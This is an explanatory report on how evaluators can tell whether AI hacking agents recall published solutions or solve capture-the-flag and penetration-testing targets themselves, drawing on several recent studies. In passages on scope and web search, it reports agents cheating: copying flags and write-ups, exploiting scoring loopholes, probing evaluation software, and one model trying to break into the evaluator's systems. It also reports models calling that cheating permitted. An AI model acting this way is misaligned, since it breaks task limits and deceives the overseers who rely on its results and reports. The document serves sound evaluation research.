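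CAISI warns that reviewers who read only a few transcripts will often miss such cases. If agents cheat in 1% of runs, a random sample of 50 transcripts has about a 60% chance of containing no example.

### Telling lookup from recall

An unsupported fact could come from training or from a source that the trace doesn't show, so the log has to include everything the agent retrieved. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three of Perplexity's web search agents on three question sets and recorded every source the agents retrieved. They then used a simple text search to look among these sources for copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, the agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of questions. In one case, the agent calculated an answer, found a different one in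 the dataset and used that instead.

Retrieving an answer doesn't prove that the agent needed it. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the affected questions again, and accuracy fell by about 15%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, agents had done no better on questions where they found a copy than on the rest, but the most thorough of the three agents did worse on those same questions once the site was blocked.

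An evaluator can adapt this test to intrusions by cutting the agent off from the web and repeating the run. If the agent still uses the employee's password before opening the settings file, it didn't look the password up online, and the main remaining explanations are recall and leftover files. Blocking only a few known write-up sites is less reliable. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only modestly, while removing search lowered them much more on two of the three question sets. Some of that difference reflects legitimate research, but copies of the answers on other sites may also have contributed.

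### Passwords on a public practice network

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, checked whether an AI agent used passwords before it had found them. They tested the agent on GOAD, a public practice network built around Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The agent started inside the network, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded, and tried to take over accounts. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack, and GPT-4o chose and ran the commands.

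GOAD's passwords appear in public material, so a model may have trained on them. Happe and Cito expected a contaminated model to use a well-known password and skip the attacks that normally provide initial access. They call such a sequence non-causal because nothing earlier in the run explains how the agent could have known the password. They searched their logs for such sequences and found none.

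In one run, the agent captured an account's password in scrambled form, but its cracking tools couldn't read the format. It captured the password again in a format they could read, recovered it with a public list of common passwords, and confirmed that the login worked. An agent that remembered the password, and was willing to use it, could have skipped all of this, so the run is reasonable evidence that the agent didn't recall that password.

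A trace that shows the agent getting a password through an attack is much weaker evidence against recall of the route than against recall of the password, because a model might remember that the account is open to that attack without remembering the password. Happe and Cito also gave the agent a list of possible usernames, modelled on one in a public GOAD walkthrough. The list replaced the research that a real attacker would do beforehand, but it meant that knowing a username was no longer a sign of recall. It may also have steered the agent towards the attacks in the walkthrough.

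The instructions may also have suppressed some shortcuts. They prohibited guessing passwords against live accounts, because real attackers avoid the attention this attracts. A model that partly remembered a password might have taken this rule as a reason not to try it. The result also applies only to 2024 versions of o1 and GPT-4o, and later models may remember more.

### Long runs as evidence

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, use the length of their agents' runs as evidence that the agents did not recall flags from memory. CyberEvolver is an agent that revises its own instructions and tools after failing on a target, then tries again. The researchers tested it on three public benchmarks, including 192 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, and audited the successful runs for leaked solutions. On the challenges with flags, they looked for runs in which the agent submitted a flag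 before interacting meaningfully with the target, or without support in earlier responses.

Fan and colleagues report that successful runs generally did not look like this. Agents spent several steps inspecting the target, running tools and revising their attempts, and typically used hundreds of thousands of tokens. The researchers contrast this with submitting a remembered flag immediately, which would use few tokens. They don't say how many runs they audited or how many were exceptions.

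The token totals add less than they seem to, because an agent rereads the growing conversation at every step. If each step adds $c$ tokens, a run of $n$ steps processes roughly

$$c\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on NYU CTF Bench, CyberEvolver's runs averaged 27 steps and about 419,000 tokens, which works out at only 1,100 tokens per step, or a page or two of text. These averages include failed runs as well. If one run in 20 had submitted a remembered flag at its first step, and the others had averaged 28.4 steps, the overall average would still have been 27. The check for support in earlier responses is better evidence because it applies to each successful run.

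The run's length and the support for the flag don't rule out route recall, because an agent following a remembered walkthrough can easily take 27 steps and still reads the flag from the target. Where the agent spent its steps is more informative than how many it took. It probably didn't remember route A if it spent 20 steps exploring Millrace's upload form and management page before noticing the backup, but it may well have if it went straight to the backup and spent 20 steps repairing a failed login.

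In discussing their benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't rule out earlier exposure to write-ups, advisories or outlines of an attack. They conclude only that memorized answers are unlikely to be the main explanation for CyberEvolver's gains. The comparison with the original agent supports this better than the length of the runs does. With the same models, CyberEvolver solved an average of 13.6 percentage points more tasks than the unrevised agent did in 16 attempts. Both versions had the same memory of the flags, so flag recall alone can't easily explain the difference. Better instructions might still have helped the models act on routes they partly remembered.

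CyberEvolver's design can also mislead an analyst tracing facts. Many of its revisions add written playbooks, which the agent can load during a later attempt, and their text then appears in the log as a response. If a model wrote a remembered path or password into a playbook, the agent would appear to have read it before using it. The analyst has to treat any text a model wrote, including playbooks and notes from earlier attempts, as the agent's own writing, and trace each fact in it back to a response from the target.

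## What an undocumented route shows

Suppose an agent captures the Millrace flag by route C, through the management page. All four write-ups describe route A, so the agent can't have copied its route from any of them and must have solved at least part of the problem during the run. This inference looks stronger than the argument that an exact match shows contamination, because a competent agent can find a published route without having read about it.

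However, the analyst knows only that a search found no account of route C. Suppose there was a 30% chance that somebody had published one, and that the search would have found it 80% of the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that an account exists is still

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.2}{0.3\times 0.2+0.7}\approx 8\%.$$

The agent could also have copied from something other than a write-up of Millrace. If another practice machine runs the same management page with the same default password, the agent could have learned most of route C from a write-up of that machine. The run would then be free of contamination, because the agent used general knowledge rather than recall of the target, but the agent would have discovered very little.

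Even a route that no source describes may take little problem-solving. An author who has one working route doesn't need to look for another, so an agent that tries every standard attack in turn will sometimes succeed with one that nobody described. Trying a default password is one of the easiest such attacks.

As a rough estimate under the earlier assumptions about memory, route C's start with an undocumented option has a likelihood ratio of 0.15, which lowers a 50% probability of contamination to 13%. If the agent would start with the backup 55% of the time anyway, as on the control machine, the ratio is 0.22 and the probability falls only to 18%.

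### Checking that a route is new

Before calling a route new, the analyst should search again for write-ups, looking for the weakness used as well as the machine's name. The search should also include write-ups in languages other than English and solution scripts posted without explanation.

Every account that turns up needs a date, not only the official write-up. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MazeRunner*, criticise an earlier evaluation of PentestGPT-V2, an automated attack system, for considering only when official write-ups appeared. The system could search the web and retrieved write-ups by other people.

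A date can also rule out contamination for a route that isn't new. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by GPT-5.4 on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. An automated testing system first reported the flaw in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. The agent received a short description and a five-line input that triggered the flaw. On the release version of the program, that input produced only a harmless error, but the agent developed it into an attack that could run code of its choice, with several standard defences switched off. The agent used the flaw it was given, so its route was the intended one, but it can't have learned of that flaw from the report.

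Players use the term "unintended solution" for a working route that the maker did not plan. Such routes may be described only in a forum thread or in the maker's notes on a correction, where a search for write-ups would miss them. For example, CAISI mentions a blog post by CVE-Bench's developers about loopholes they had to close in the benchmark, which tests attacks on real software. A model trained on posts like this could learn of an unintended solution even if its training data included no write-up.

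The analyst should then check whether only the order of the steps is new, as in the run where the agent searched Millrace's website before listing its services. A route is new only if it exploits a weakness that no documented route uses, or if exploiting one weakness makes another usable in a way that no documented route shows.

An expert should be able to repeat the route on a clean copy of the machine. If the expert fails, the original run may have depended on a file left by an earlier run, or the analyst may have misread which step gave the agent control.

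### Known weaknesses in a new combination

A route that passes these checks may combine known weaknesses in a new way, exploit a weakness the designers did not plan, or reach the goal through a fault in the test. Each possibility supports a very different conclusion about the agent.

Route B on Millrace is a new combination of a textbook upload flaw and the scheduled task that the write-ups describe. The agent could have remembered how to exploit each weakness and worked out only that the first would give it access to the second.

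Models can supply such parts from memory. Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a simulation of the data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The model instantly recognised a publicised vulnerability and wrote working code to exploit it, without looking it up or revising the code. It succeeded in two of five attempts. Accounts of the real breach are public, so this is not an example of a new route, but it shows that a model can use remembered attacks on a particular network without a walkthrough of that network. When an agent combines known weaknesses, the evidence of problem-solving is in how it connected them.

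### Weaknesses that nobody planned

The best measurements of unplanned routes come from *ExploitGym*, whose team includes staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It contains 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each task gives the agent one flaw, an input that triggers it, and two hours to build a working attack from the flaw and retrieve a flag. The environment generates a new flag each time, so no model can have memorized it. A second AI agent then reads the run and judges whether the attack used the supplied flaw.

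The table gives the results with standard defences switched off. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Model | Flags captured | Through the supplied flaw | Another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
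| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Agents captured 206 of 575 flags without using the supplied flaw. Wang and colleagues read traces of these runs and found two patterns. More often, the agent noticed a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit and switched to it. Less often, it decided that the supplied flaw was useless and looked for entirely new ways to attack the program, sometimes by reading the source code and in a few cases by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks it.

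Wang and colleagues conclude that agents can find and exploit vulnerabilities without prior knowledge of them. This is plausible for the runs that used fuzzing, because the trace then shows where the agent learned of the flaw. But the last column can include flaws the agent remembered as well as flaws it discovered. Wang and colleagues note that agents may already know of flaws in older software versions, and they also instructed the judge to reject attacks that reproduced a known public exploit. To separate remembered flaws from discovered ones, an analyst would have to look up each alternative flaw and compare its publication date with the model's training data.

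The share of flags captured by undocumented routes is also a poor measure of inventiveness. It was highest for GLM-5.1, at seven of 11, and lowest for GPT-5.4, at 11 of 65, even though GPT-5.4 was much stronger on these tasks.

The judgements seem reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 59 runs and could not decide about one. On the other 58, a judge running on GPT-5.5 matched their labels every time, and one running on Claude Opus 4.6 matched them 56 times. Both times the Claude judge was wrong, it classified an attack through an unrelated flaw as one through the supplied flaw. That judge was the only one used for the Mythos Preview runs, so the true figure there may be slightly above 69.

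Attacks on whole networks take more steps, so they offer more places to depart from the designers' plan. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on two simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

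AISI gives the number of steps and completions in these two posts but does not describe the routes, so the results are not evidence that the model found an unplanned way through. If a run misses a planned step, a reader can't tell from the count whether the model failed at that step or bypassed it.

### Faults in the test

An agent can also succeed because the scoring program accepts something the evaluator did not intend. CAISI found this on CVE-Bench, where the agent's task is to exploit a particular vulnerability from a public catalogue. To prove that its attack works, the agent must cause a specified effect on the target server, such as creating a file or making the server unresponsive. The scoring program checks for the effect but can't identify what caused it.

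CAISI uses its own version of the benchmark, combining some public tasks with private ones. Several models, including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini, caused the required effect without exploiting the intended vulnerability. CAISI's chart covers 15 tasks and, like its Cybench counts, doesn't give comparable rates for the models. On some tasks, several models found ways around the same vulnerability. An easy loophole explains this agreement at least as well as a shared source in the training data does.

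Whether such a run is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. In CAISI's published example, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would make the server hang, but it took the server offline by a cruder method. The run could reasonably count as a success in a test of whether the model can disrupt a server, but not in a test of whether it can exploit that flaw. It suggests that the agent was not copying a published exploit for the flaw, but it shows little skill, much like submitting an exposed flag in the study by Milner and colleagues.

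If an agent may use any weakness it finds, the task's scope gives a clearer boundary. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or rule-breaking action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. By this definition, Millrace's management page is a legitimate target even though no write-up mentions it, but the computer that records the scores is not.

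Every model that AISI examined in its cyber tests tried to cheat in some runs. Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. If the attempt had succeeded, the route would have been undocumented and technically impressive, but it would not have gone through the target.

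An agent's own account is an unreliable guide to whether it stayed in scope. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and even those that acknowledged the action often called it permitted. An evaluator therefore has to examine the run itself. *ExploitGym* uses a judge to do this, and *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on programs without their source code, also checks how the agent obtained a correct flag before accepting it.

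### Why one new route clears so little

An undocumented route is evidence about the run that contains it, but the model may still remember the write-ups and use them in most other runs. Of the 20 successful runs on Millrace, 18 took route A, and the comparison with the control machine suggested that recall might explain 78% of the 20 runs. If the remaining 22% followed the control's pattern, where 45% took route B or C, about 10% of all runs would take an undocumented route. That is two runs in 20, the number observed, so a model that relies heavily on memory could easily have produced both.

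An evaluator who publishes only the most original trace can badly mislead readers. If a contaminated agent departs from the write-ups in one run in ten, it has a $1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$ chance of taking at least one undocumented route in 20 runs. The evaluator should report how many runs succeeded and how many of those took an undocumented route. Even a high share on one machine isn't evidence about contamination on the benchmark's other machines, which have their own write-ups.

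Sometimes a route's novelty removes the suspicion of contamination from only part of a run. Suppose an agent finds the Millrace backup, extracts the password and logs in as the employee, as in route A. It then gains administrator control through an old operating system flaw that Millrace's maker had overlooked. Coding that step as E gives the route SWGPLEF. This route is undocumented and has an edit distance of 0.25 from route A, but its first five steps match the write-ups.

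If the agent tried the documented option first at each of the three free choices in that stretch, the combined ratio is about 20, which raises a 2% prior to 29%. An agent that remembered only the first half of the write-up would have to improvise the rest, so the analyst should assess the two stretches separately. For such an agent, treating the later departure as independent evidence against recall would wrongly multiply the ratio by 0.15 and lower the probability to 6%.

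Faulty memory can even cause a new route. Suppose an agent remembers a password stored in Millrace's backup but wrongly recalls that it opens the management page. The password fails there, so the agent tries the default one and finishes by route C. With the dead ends removed, the route is SWMDKF, which shows no sign of the backup, but the full trace still contains the failed login. If the agent tried the password before it had opened the backup, the failed login is good evidence of recall, even though the run took an undocumented route.

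The absence of undocumented routes is informative only if the agent could have taken one, which rules out machines with a single working route. With three equally attractive routes, an agent with no memory of the published solution has only a 0.4% chance of taking the documented one five times in a row. But if it would take that route 80% of the time out of habit alone, the chance rises to 33%.

### Targets with room for a new route

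Li and colleagues compare targets that have a single path with targets whose paths branch. On Vulhub and XBOW, two public collections of vulnerable software, a typical task has one open port, one service and one flaw that leads directly to the goal. Three of the four systems they tried fully compromised these targets, while the fourth stopped to wait for human instructions. Li and colleagues attribute the success partly to the simple structure and partly to memory, because they saw models recognise the environments and quickly produce known solutions. They don't report how often this happened. Agents had little opportunity to find a new route on such targets, so the absence of new routes would not have shown whether they were recalling a solution or working it out.

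Li and colleagues' example of a branching target is Interpreter, a Hack The Box machine released in February 2026 with several potential paths and false leads. They divide its main path into 14 sub-tasks, each of which depends on a clue such as a software version, a database password or the settings of an internal service. An agent can leave this path at many points, and most of the alternatives lead nowhere. Claude Code looked for write-ups online, while other systems kept repeating failed logins or probed services unrelated to the main path.

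Li and colleagues' system, MazeRunner, uses one AI agent to plan, another to carry out the plan and a third to diagnose failures. In their illustrative run on Interpreter, a downloaded attack script failed and the system switched to a different tool. Although this was a good recovery, both tools exploited the same flaw, so the route was not new. MazeRunner gained administrator control only after people had cracked a password for it. Li and colleagues left this run out of their formal evaluation, in which no system completed more than eight of the 14 sub-tasks. Interpreter illustrates the room an agent can have for novelty, but the formal runs contain no complete route, old or new, to compare with the documented one.

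Li and colleagues also measure how widely an agent explores. They draw its decisions as a graph and compute

$$\text{breadth}=\sum_{v}\max(\text{out}(v)-1,\,0),$$

where $\text{out}(v)$ is the number of branches the agent pursued from decision $v$. An agent that goes straight down route A scores 0, and one that tries all three of Millrace's openings before settling on the backup scores at least 2. High breadth on a run that ends in a documented route suggests that the agent searched for it. The measure rewards fruitless attempts as much as useful ones, though, so it can't show that an agent found anything new.

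The researchers think an agent that picks the correct branch immediately and succeeds in one flawless attempt has probably seen the solution in training, but one of their own results is a reason for caution. On Principal, a machine released in March 2026, MazeRunner with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained administrator control in 79 commands, only seven of which they classed as invalid. The machine is newer than the model's training data, so memory of its write-up can't explain such a direct run. Principal may be straightforward, since five of the eight combinations of system and model gained full control of it.

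In the paper's strongest statement about novelty, Li and colleagues say that Kimi K3, a newer model, found attack paths outside the canonical solutions. They don't say which machines these paths were on, how often Kimi K3 found them or what they were, so nobody can apply the checks for novelty.

*AIRTBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on AI systems, describes a case in more detail. Only 6% of human operators solved its "turtle" challenge, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 solved it with three different strategies. A single published solution could match at most one of these, although each model might still have adapted a technique published elsewhere.

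A machine with several possible routes is most useful for detecting contamination when the documented route is unusual. Li and colleagues found that when several attacks look workable, models tend to choose the most common one. On Garfield, a difficult Windows machine, MazeRunner spent its effort on well-known attacks and never reached the obscure weakness that the solution required. If a machine like this also had a common, exploitable weakness that the write-ups didn't mention, an agent with no memory of them would probably use it. An agent that went straight to the obscure weakness would be much more suspicious.

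## Testing on altered and unpublished targets

If a good solver would take Millrace's documented route without having seen the write-ups, its traces may be identical to those of an agent that remembers them. The analyst needs to know what the tested agent would have done without the write-ups, and its runs on Millrace don't show this.

The unpublished machine used earlier can serve as a control. On it, the agent took the equivalent of route A in 55% of its successful runs. If it would take route A equally often on Millrace with no memory of the write-ups, a match has a likelihood ratio of at most $1/0.55\approx 1.8$. That would raise a 2% prior probability of contamination to at most 3.6%.

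A control that closely matches the public target is hard to build from scratch. Evaluators can instead disguise the public target, or block its documented route so that a remembered solution fails. They can also use challenges that have no published solutions yet, though these match the public target less closely.

### Disguising the target

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) introduced Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites the source code of a Python challenge without changing what the program does. It produces 24 versions of each challenge, including the original. The researchers applied it to 14 challenges from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. They tested 13 configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, five times on every version, for a total of 24,960 runs. Each run had a budget of 200,000 tokens and three chances to submit the flag.

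Some versions only rename the variables, functions and classes. Others add misleading comments, unused functions, or loops and conditional blocks that do nothing. A combined version adds some of each. A separate program, PyObfuscator, produces the most drastic versions by renaming everything, encrypting the text strings and compressing the code. The table gives the share of runs that captured the flag.

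| Version of the challenge | Success |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Renamed | 97.3% |
| Renamed, with comments added | 96.1% |
| Loops added | 88.5% |
| Combined insertions | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with combined insertions | 55.7% |
| PyObfuscator | 28.4% |
| Conditionals added, then PyObfuscator | 22.9% |

The high success rates under renaming suggest that agents don't depend on familiar names in the code. Agents may still be recalling the route, because every version in a family keeps the same exploit strategy. In one InterCode-CTF challenge, the solver has to disable a command that ends the program early. An agent that remembers this only has to find the command in the rewritten file, and renaming variables does little to prevent that. Evolve-CTF also leaves the task description unchanged, so the agent may recognise the challenge before it opens the file.

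The low success rates don't show recall either. The agent ran out of tokens in 97.9% of the failures and used up its three submissions on wrong flags in only 1.1%. Agents made 8,776 tool calls in total with the combined insertions, compared with 4,440 on the originals, because they had to search much more code for the relevant lines. An agent that remembered the solution would have had to do the same search.

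The PyObfuscator results provide some evidence about flag recall, because the obfuscated program still yields the same flag and an agent that remembered it could submit it without reading any code. In three of the 16 challenges, the solver only has to run the file, and agents solved nearly all versions of those. If they had solved every version, the overall solve rate of 28.4% would imply a rate of about 12% on the other 13 challenges. Flag recall can therefore explain few of the solves on those 13, assuming that an agent that remembers a flag would submit it.

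The choice of challenges limits how far these results generalise. Honarvar and colleagues kept only challenges that four earlier models could already solve reliably, since disguising a challenge reveals little if no model can solve it. If contamination made some challenges easy, this selection would have favoured those challenges.

An evaluator studying routes could use a disguise differently, by changing Millrace's company name, machine name, file paths and passwords while leaving the three openings as easy to find as before. Suppose the agent then takes route A in 55% of runs, down from 90%. Since the machine is no harder, the earlier preference probably depended on recognising Millrace. If the agent still takes route A in 90% of runs, the result is ambiguous, because the agent may habitually try backups first or may recognise the machine from its layout.

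The new passwords also allow a more direct test, because an agent that tries the employee's old password on the disguised machine can't have read it there. Evolve-CTF's published results can't be used for either test, because they cover solves, tool calls and token use but not routes.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, disguised whole applications when they tested their attack system, CHECKMATE. They randomly sampled 120 targets from Vulhub and anonymized the images, the packaged files from which each target starts, so that agents would not recognise them as Vulhub challenges. This was a sensible precaution, since models in the later *MazeRunner* study recognised Vulhub environments. CHECKMATE obtained an interactive shell, a working command prompt on the target, in 88% of its attempts.

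The researchers report no results for the same targets with their original labels, so the effect of anonymizing them is unknown. Anonymizing also hid less than the Millrace disguise would. It conceals which collection an image came from, but an agent can usually still find out which application is running. In the CHECKMATE tests, Wang and colleagues observed that agents sometimes skipped the investigation and wrote an attack from what they already knew.

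That behaviour need not be contamination, because a Vulhub target runs real software and the same attack would work on any server running that version. It is much easier to tell recall of the target from general knowledge on a machine like Millrace, whose maker chose the paths, passwords and combination of weaknesses.

### Closing the documented route

Remembering the route still helps an agent on a disguised machine. The evaluator can instead make the documented route fail and leave another one open. On Millrace, they can do this simply by changing the employee's password and leaving the old one in the backup, so that route A ends in a failed login, or by deleting the backup. Routes B and C work in both cases.

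| Change to Millrace | What recall predicts | What reasoning predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Backup deleted | The agent requests the backup's old path, although no response has mentioned it | The agent has no reason to request that path |
| Employee's password changed | The agent keeps returning to the failed login | The agent treats the password as out of date and tries another opening |

A request for the deleted file is the clearer sign of contamination, if the path is too unusual to guess. The failed login is harder to interpret, because some agents persist with whatever they try. Wang and colleagues found that two coding agents, Codex and Gemini Code Assist, often failed to notice that a route was unproductive and could stay on the same command for a long time. The targets were anonymized, and the researchers attributed the behaviour to poor self-correction. Contamination can also go unnoticed,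 because a capable agent may drop a remembered route after one failure and search for another, leaving a trace that looks like reasoning from the beginning.

To allow for ordinary stubbornness, the evaluator should close the equivalent route on an unpublished control machine as well. The same comparison works for success rates. Let $s$ be the share of runs that capture the flag, with $M$ for Millrace and $C$ for the control. The extra loss on Millrace is

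$$\Delta=(s^{M}_{\text{open}}-s^{M}_{\text{closed}})-(s^{C}_{\text{open}}-s^{C}_{\text{closed}}).$$

Suppose closing the route cuts success from 90% to 40% on Millrace and from 70% to 50% on the control. The control's 20-point drop estimates how much an agent loses simply from having one fewer opening. Recall might explain the remaining 30 points of the drop on Millrace. With 40 runs in each of the four conditions, the approximate 95% interval for $\Delta$ is 2 to 58 points, so even 160 runs would only just distinguish this large effect from zero.

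The evaluator also needs to know how the agent behaves when it certainly has the published solution. One way to find out is to put the original write-up in the prompt for some runs on the closed version. If the agent still abandons route A after a single failed login, quick abandonment in the ordinary runs is no evidence against recall. If it retries the login 15 times, the evaluator can compare the ordinary runs against that behavior. A write-up in the prompt probably influences the agent more than one partly remembered from training, so these runs would give an upper limit on the effect of recall.

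Closing one route may leave a similar one open. If the employee's old password also opened the management page, an agent could still continue from the backup by a slightly different path. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) deals with the same problem in coding tests, where agents find shortcuts to the answer. Maintainers usually accept a repair if replaying the recorded shortcut fails and a reference solution still passes. As the paper points out, the failed replay shows only that the recorded route is closed, and an agent may still be able to reach the protected information by another.

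The paper's remedy is to run agents again on the repaired task. In one example from SWE-bench Pro, an agent had copied the official fix from the project's version history. Two repairs, one made by a person and one generated automatically, each stopped the replayed shortcut from retrieving the fix, and agents in new runs solved the task legitimately. On Millrace, the evaluator would replay route A to confirm that it fails, have an expert complete route B, and then read some new runs to look for variants of route A that still work.

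No published study appears to have run this experiment on hacking agents. One practical obstacle is that most existing targets offer the agent only one route. *Shell or Nothing* (2025), which introduces a more realistic penetration-testing benchmark, criticises Vulhub and Hack The Box for exposing only the intended vulnerability, without the harmless services found on a real server. Some newer Hack The Box machines have several routes, but closing the only working route on a simpler machine would make the task impossible. The evaluator would have to add a second route and check that it is about as hard as the first.

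*ATOBench* has a similar paired structure, running an agent twice on the same task, once normally and once with some of the target's responses altered before they reach the agent. The target's code, its vulnerability, the prompt and the tools stay the same, and a fixed rule decides which responses to alter, regardless of the model. Any systematic difference between the two sets of runs therefore comes from the altered responses. A remembered attack would still work, though, because the vulnerability remains open. An evaluator could use this method to make one step of a documented route appear to fail without rebuilding the machine, although the agent might continue anyway and succeed.

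The closest experiment carried out so far is in mathematics. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a widely used benchmark, and made two altered versions of each. The original method of solution still works on the simple version but no longer applies to the hard one. The simple version is like disguising a target, and the hard version is like closing a route. Comparing results on the two separates the effect of needing a new method from the effect of any change at all.

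Every model did worse on the hard versions. Many errors came from models applying the technique learned for the original problem without checking whether it still fitted. Showing a model the original problem and its solution could make this worse, which supports using a write-up in the prompt as a benchmark for recall. However, the hard versions may also be harder for a solver who has never seen the originals, which could account for part of the drop.

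*MatheMagic* (2025) measures reliance on memory directly rather than inferring it from lower scores. It changes the rules of arithmetic, gives the model examples of the new rules, and records how often the model's answer would have been right under the ordinary ones. The models often fell back on ordinary arithmetic, and the weaker ones kept doing so even after many examples. On closed Millrace, the equivalent measure is the share of runs in which the agent takes a step that would make sense only if route A still worked. Unlike a model giving a single answer to a mathematics problem, an agent can try route A, fail and recover, so the evaluator would have to count such steps in successful runs too.

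Ordinary arithmetic is also knowledge that a model should have. In both studies, a model can fail because it overuses a general technique, even if it doesn't remember any particular question. An agent that keeps trying leftover passwords on closed Millrace could be making the same mistake, which is another reason to compare it with a closed control.

### Live competitions

Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to test agents during live competitions, on challenges newer than the models' training data. A program between the agents and the competition's server makes them all appear as one team on the organisers' scoreboard. It forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, but keeps a separate record for each agent so that one agent's solve doesn't close the challenge to the others.

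The researchers entered five competitions in July and August 2025, each with 16 to 55 challenges. They ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. According to their developers, none of these models has training data from after early 2025. For comparison, the same agents attempted 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. Each agent had three attempts at each challenge, costing up to about $3 each. The table gives the share of challenges each agent solved at least once.

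| Model | Agent program | Live competitions | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 5.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 6.8% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| Average | | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Every combination did at least about twice as well on the old challenges as on the live ones. Contamination would explain this, but so would harder live challenges. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using CTFtime's competition weights, which reflect participation, results and a community vote. The mean weight was 39.6 for the live events and 31.6 for the competitions behind NYU CTF Bench. The live events were somewhat harder by this measure, though Lee and colleagues call the two sets broadly comparable.

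The weights are too coarse to separate difficulty from contamination. They rate whole competitions, while the agents succeeded or failed on single challenges. They also vary among the five live events, with two at 55 and 69 and the other three at about 25. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the two and describe their analysis as "suggestive rather than conclusive".

Comparing models doesn't help much either in telling whether exposure or difficulty explains the gap. The success rate on NYU CTF Bench was 2.4 times the rate on live challenges for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 2.2 times for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Harder live challenges could produce similar ratios, but so could similar exposure, since all three models trained on data from after 2023, when the newest challenges in NYU CTF Bench appeared.

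Even if contamination caused the whole gap, the comparison would not identify the contaminated runs, as Milner and colleagues point out.

### What web search added

Lee and colleagues also gave D-CIPHER a web search tool and ran it on NYU CTF Bench again. Its success rate, averaged over the three models, rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solves among 540 combinations of model and challenge. The new prompt told the agent to begin every challenge with a search.

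Some of these searches were ordinary research. On a 2023 challenge called target_practice, the agent read general tutorials and then analysed the program, which jumps to whatever address the player enters and already contains a function that prints the flag. The version without web search solved it the same way. This match proves little, because the attack is obvious from the program.

In other runs, the agent looked up the answer rather than recalling it from memory, as in CAISI's Cybench cases. The researchers found 71 cheating attempts in the logs. In 63, the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it found and used a write-up. On one challenge, 1nsayne, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it.

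Comparing routes could have caught at most eight of the 71 attempts (11%), because only the write-up cases could have left a documented route in the trace. In the others, the agent copied a flag, which involves no route through the target. Checking where the flag came from would be the right way to catch those.

The 71 attempts also can't be matched directly to the 62 extra solves. An agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, so the same challenge may be counted more than once, and the agent might have solved some of these challenges without cheating. Legitimate research probably accounts for part of the gain.

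### Telling an agent not to remember

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to suppress memory by instructing the original D-CIPHER, without web search, to use no pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge and to rely on its own reasoning. They left out Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was no longer available in its original form. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 14.4% to 9.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 12.8% to 10.0%. Together, the two models solved 35 of 360 instead of 49, a drop of 3.9 percentage points, or 29% of the original solves.

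Lee and colleagues conclude from this that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success probably came from contamination, but the numbers are too small to support that with much confidence. A standard test that treats the two sets of 360 as unrelated gives a probability of about 0.1 that a difference this large would arise by chance. A paired test might be more sensitive, since both sets used the same 180 challenges, but it would need the result for each challenge.

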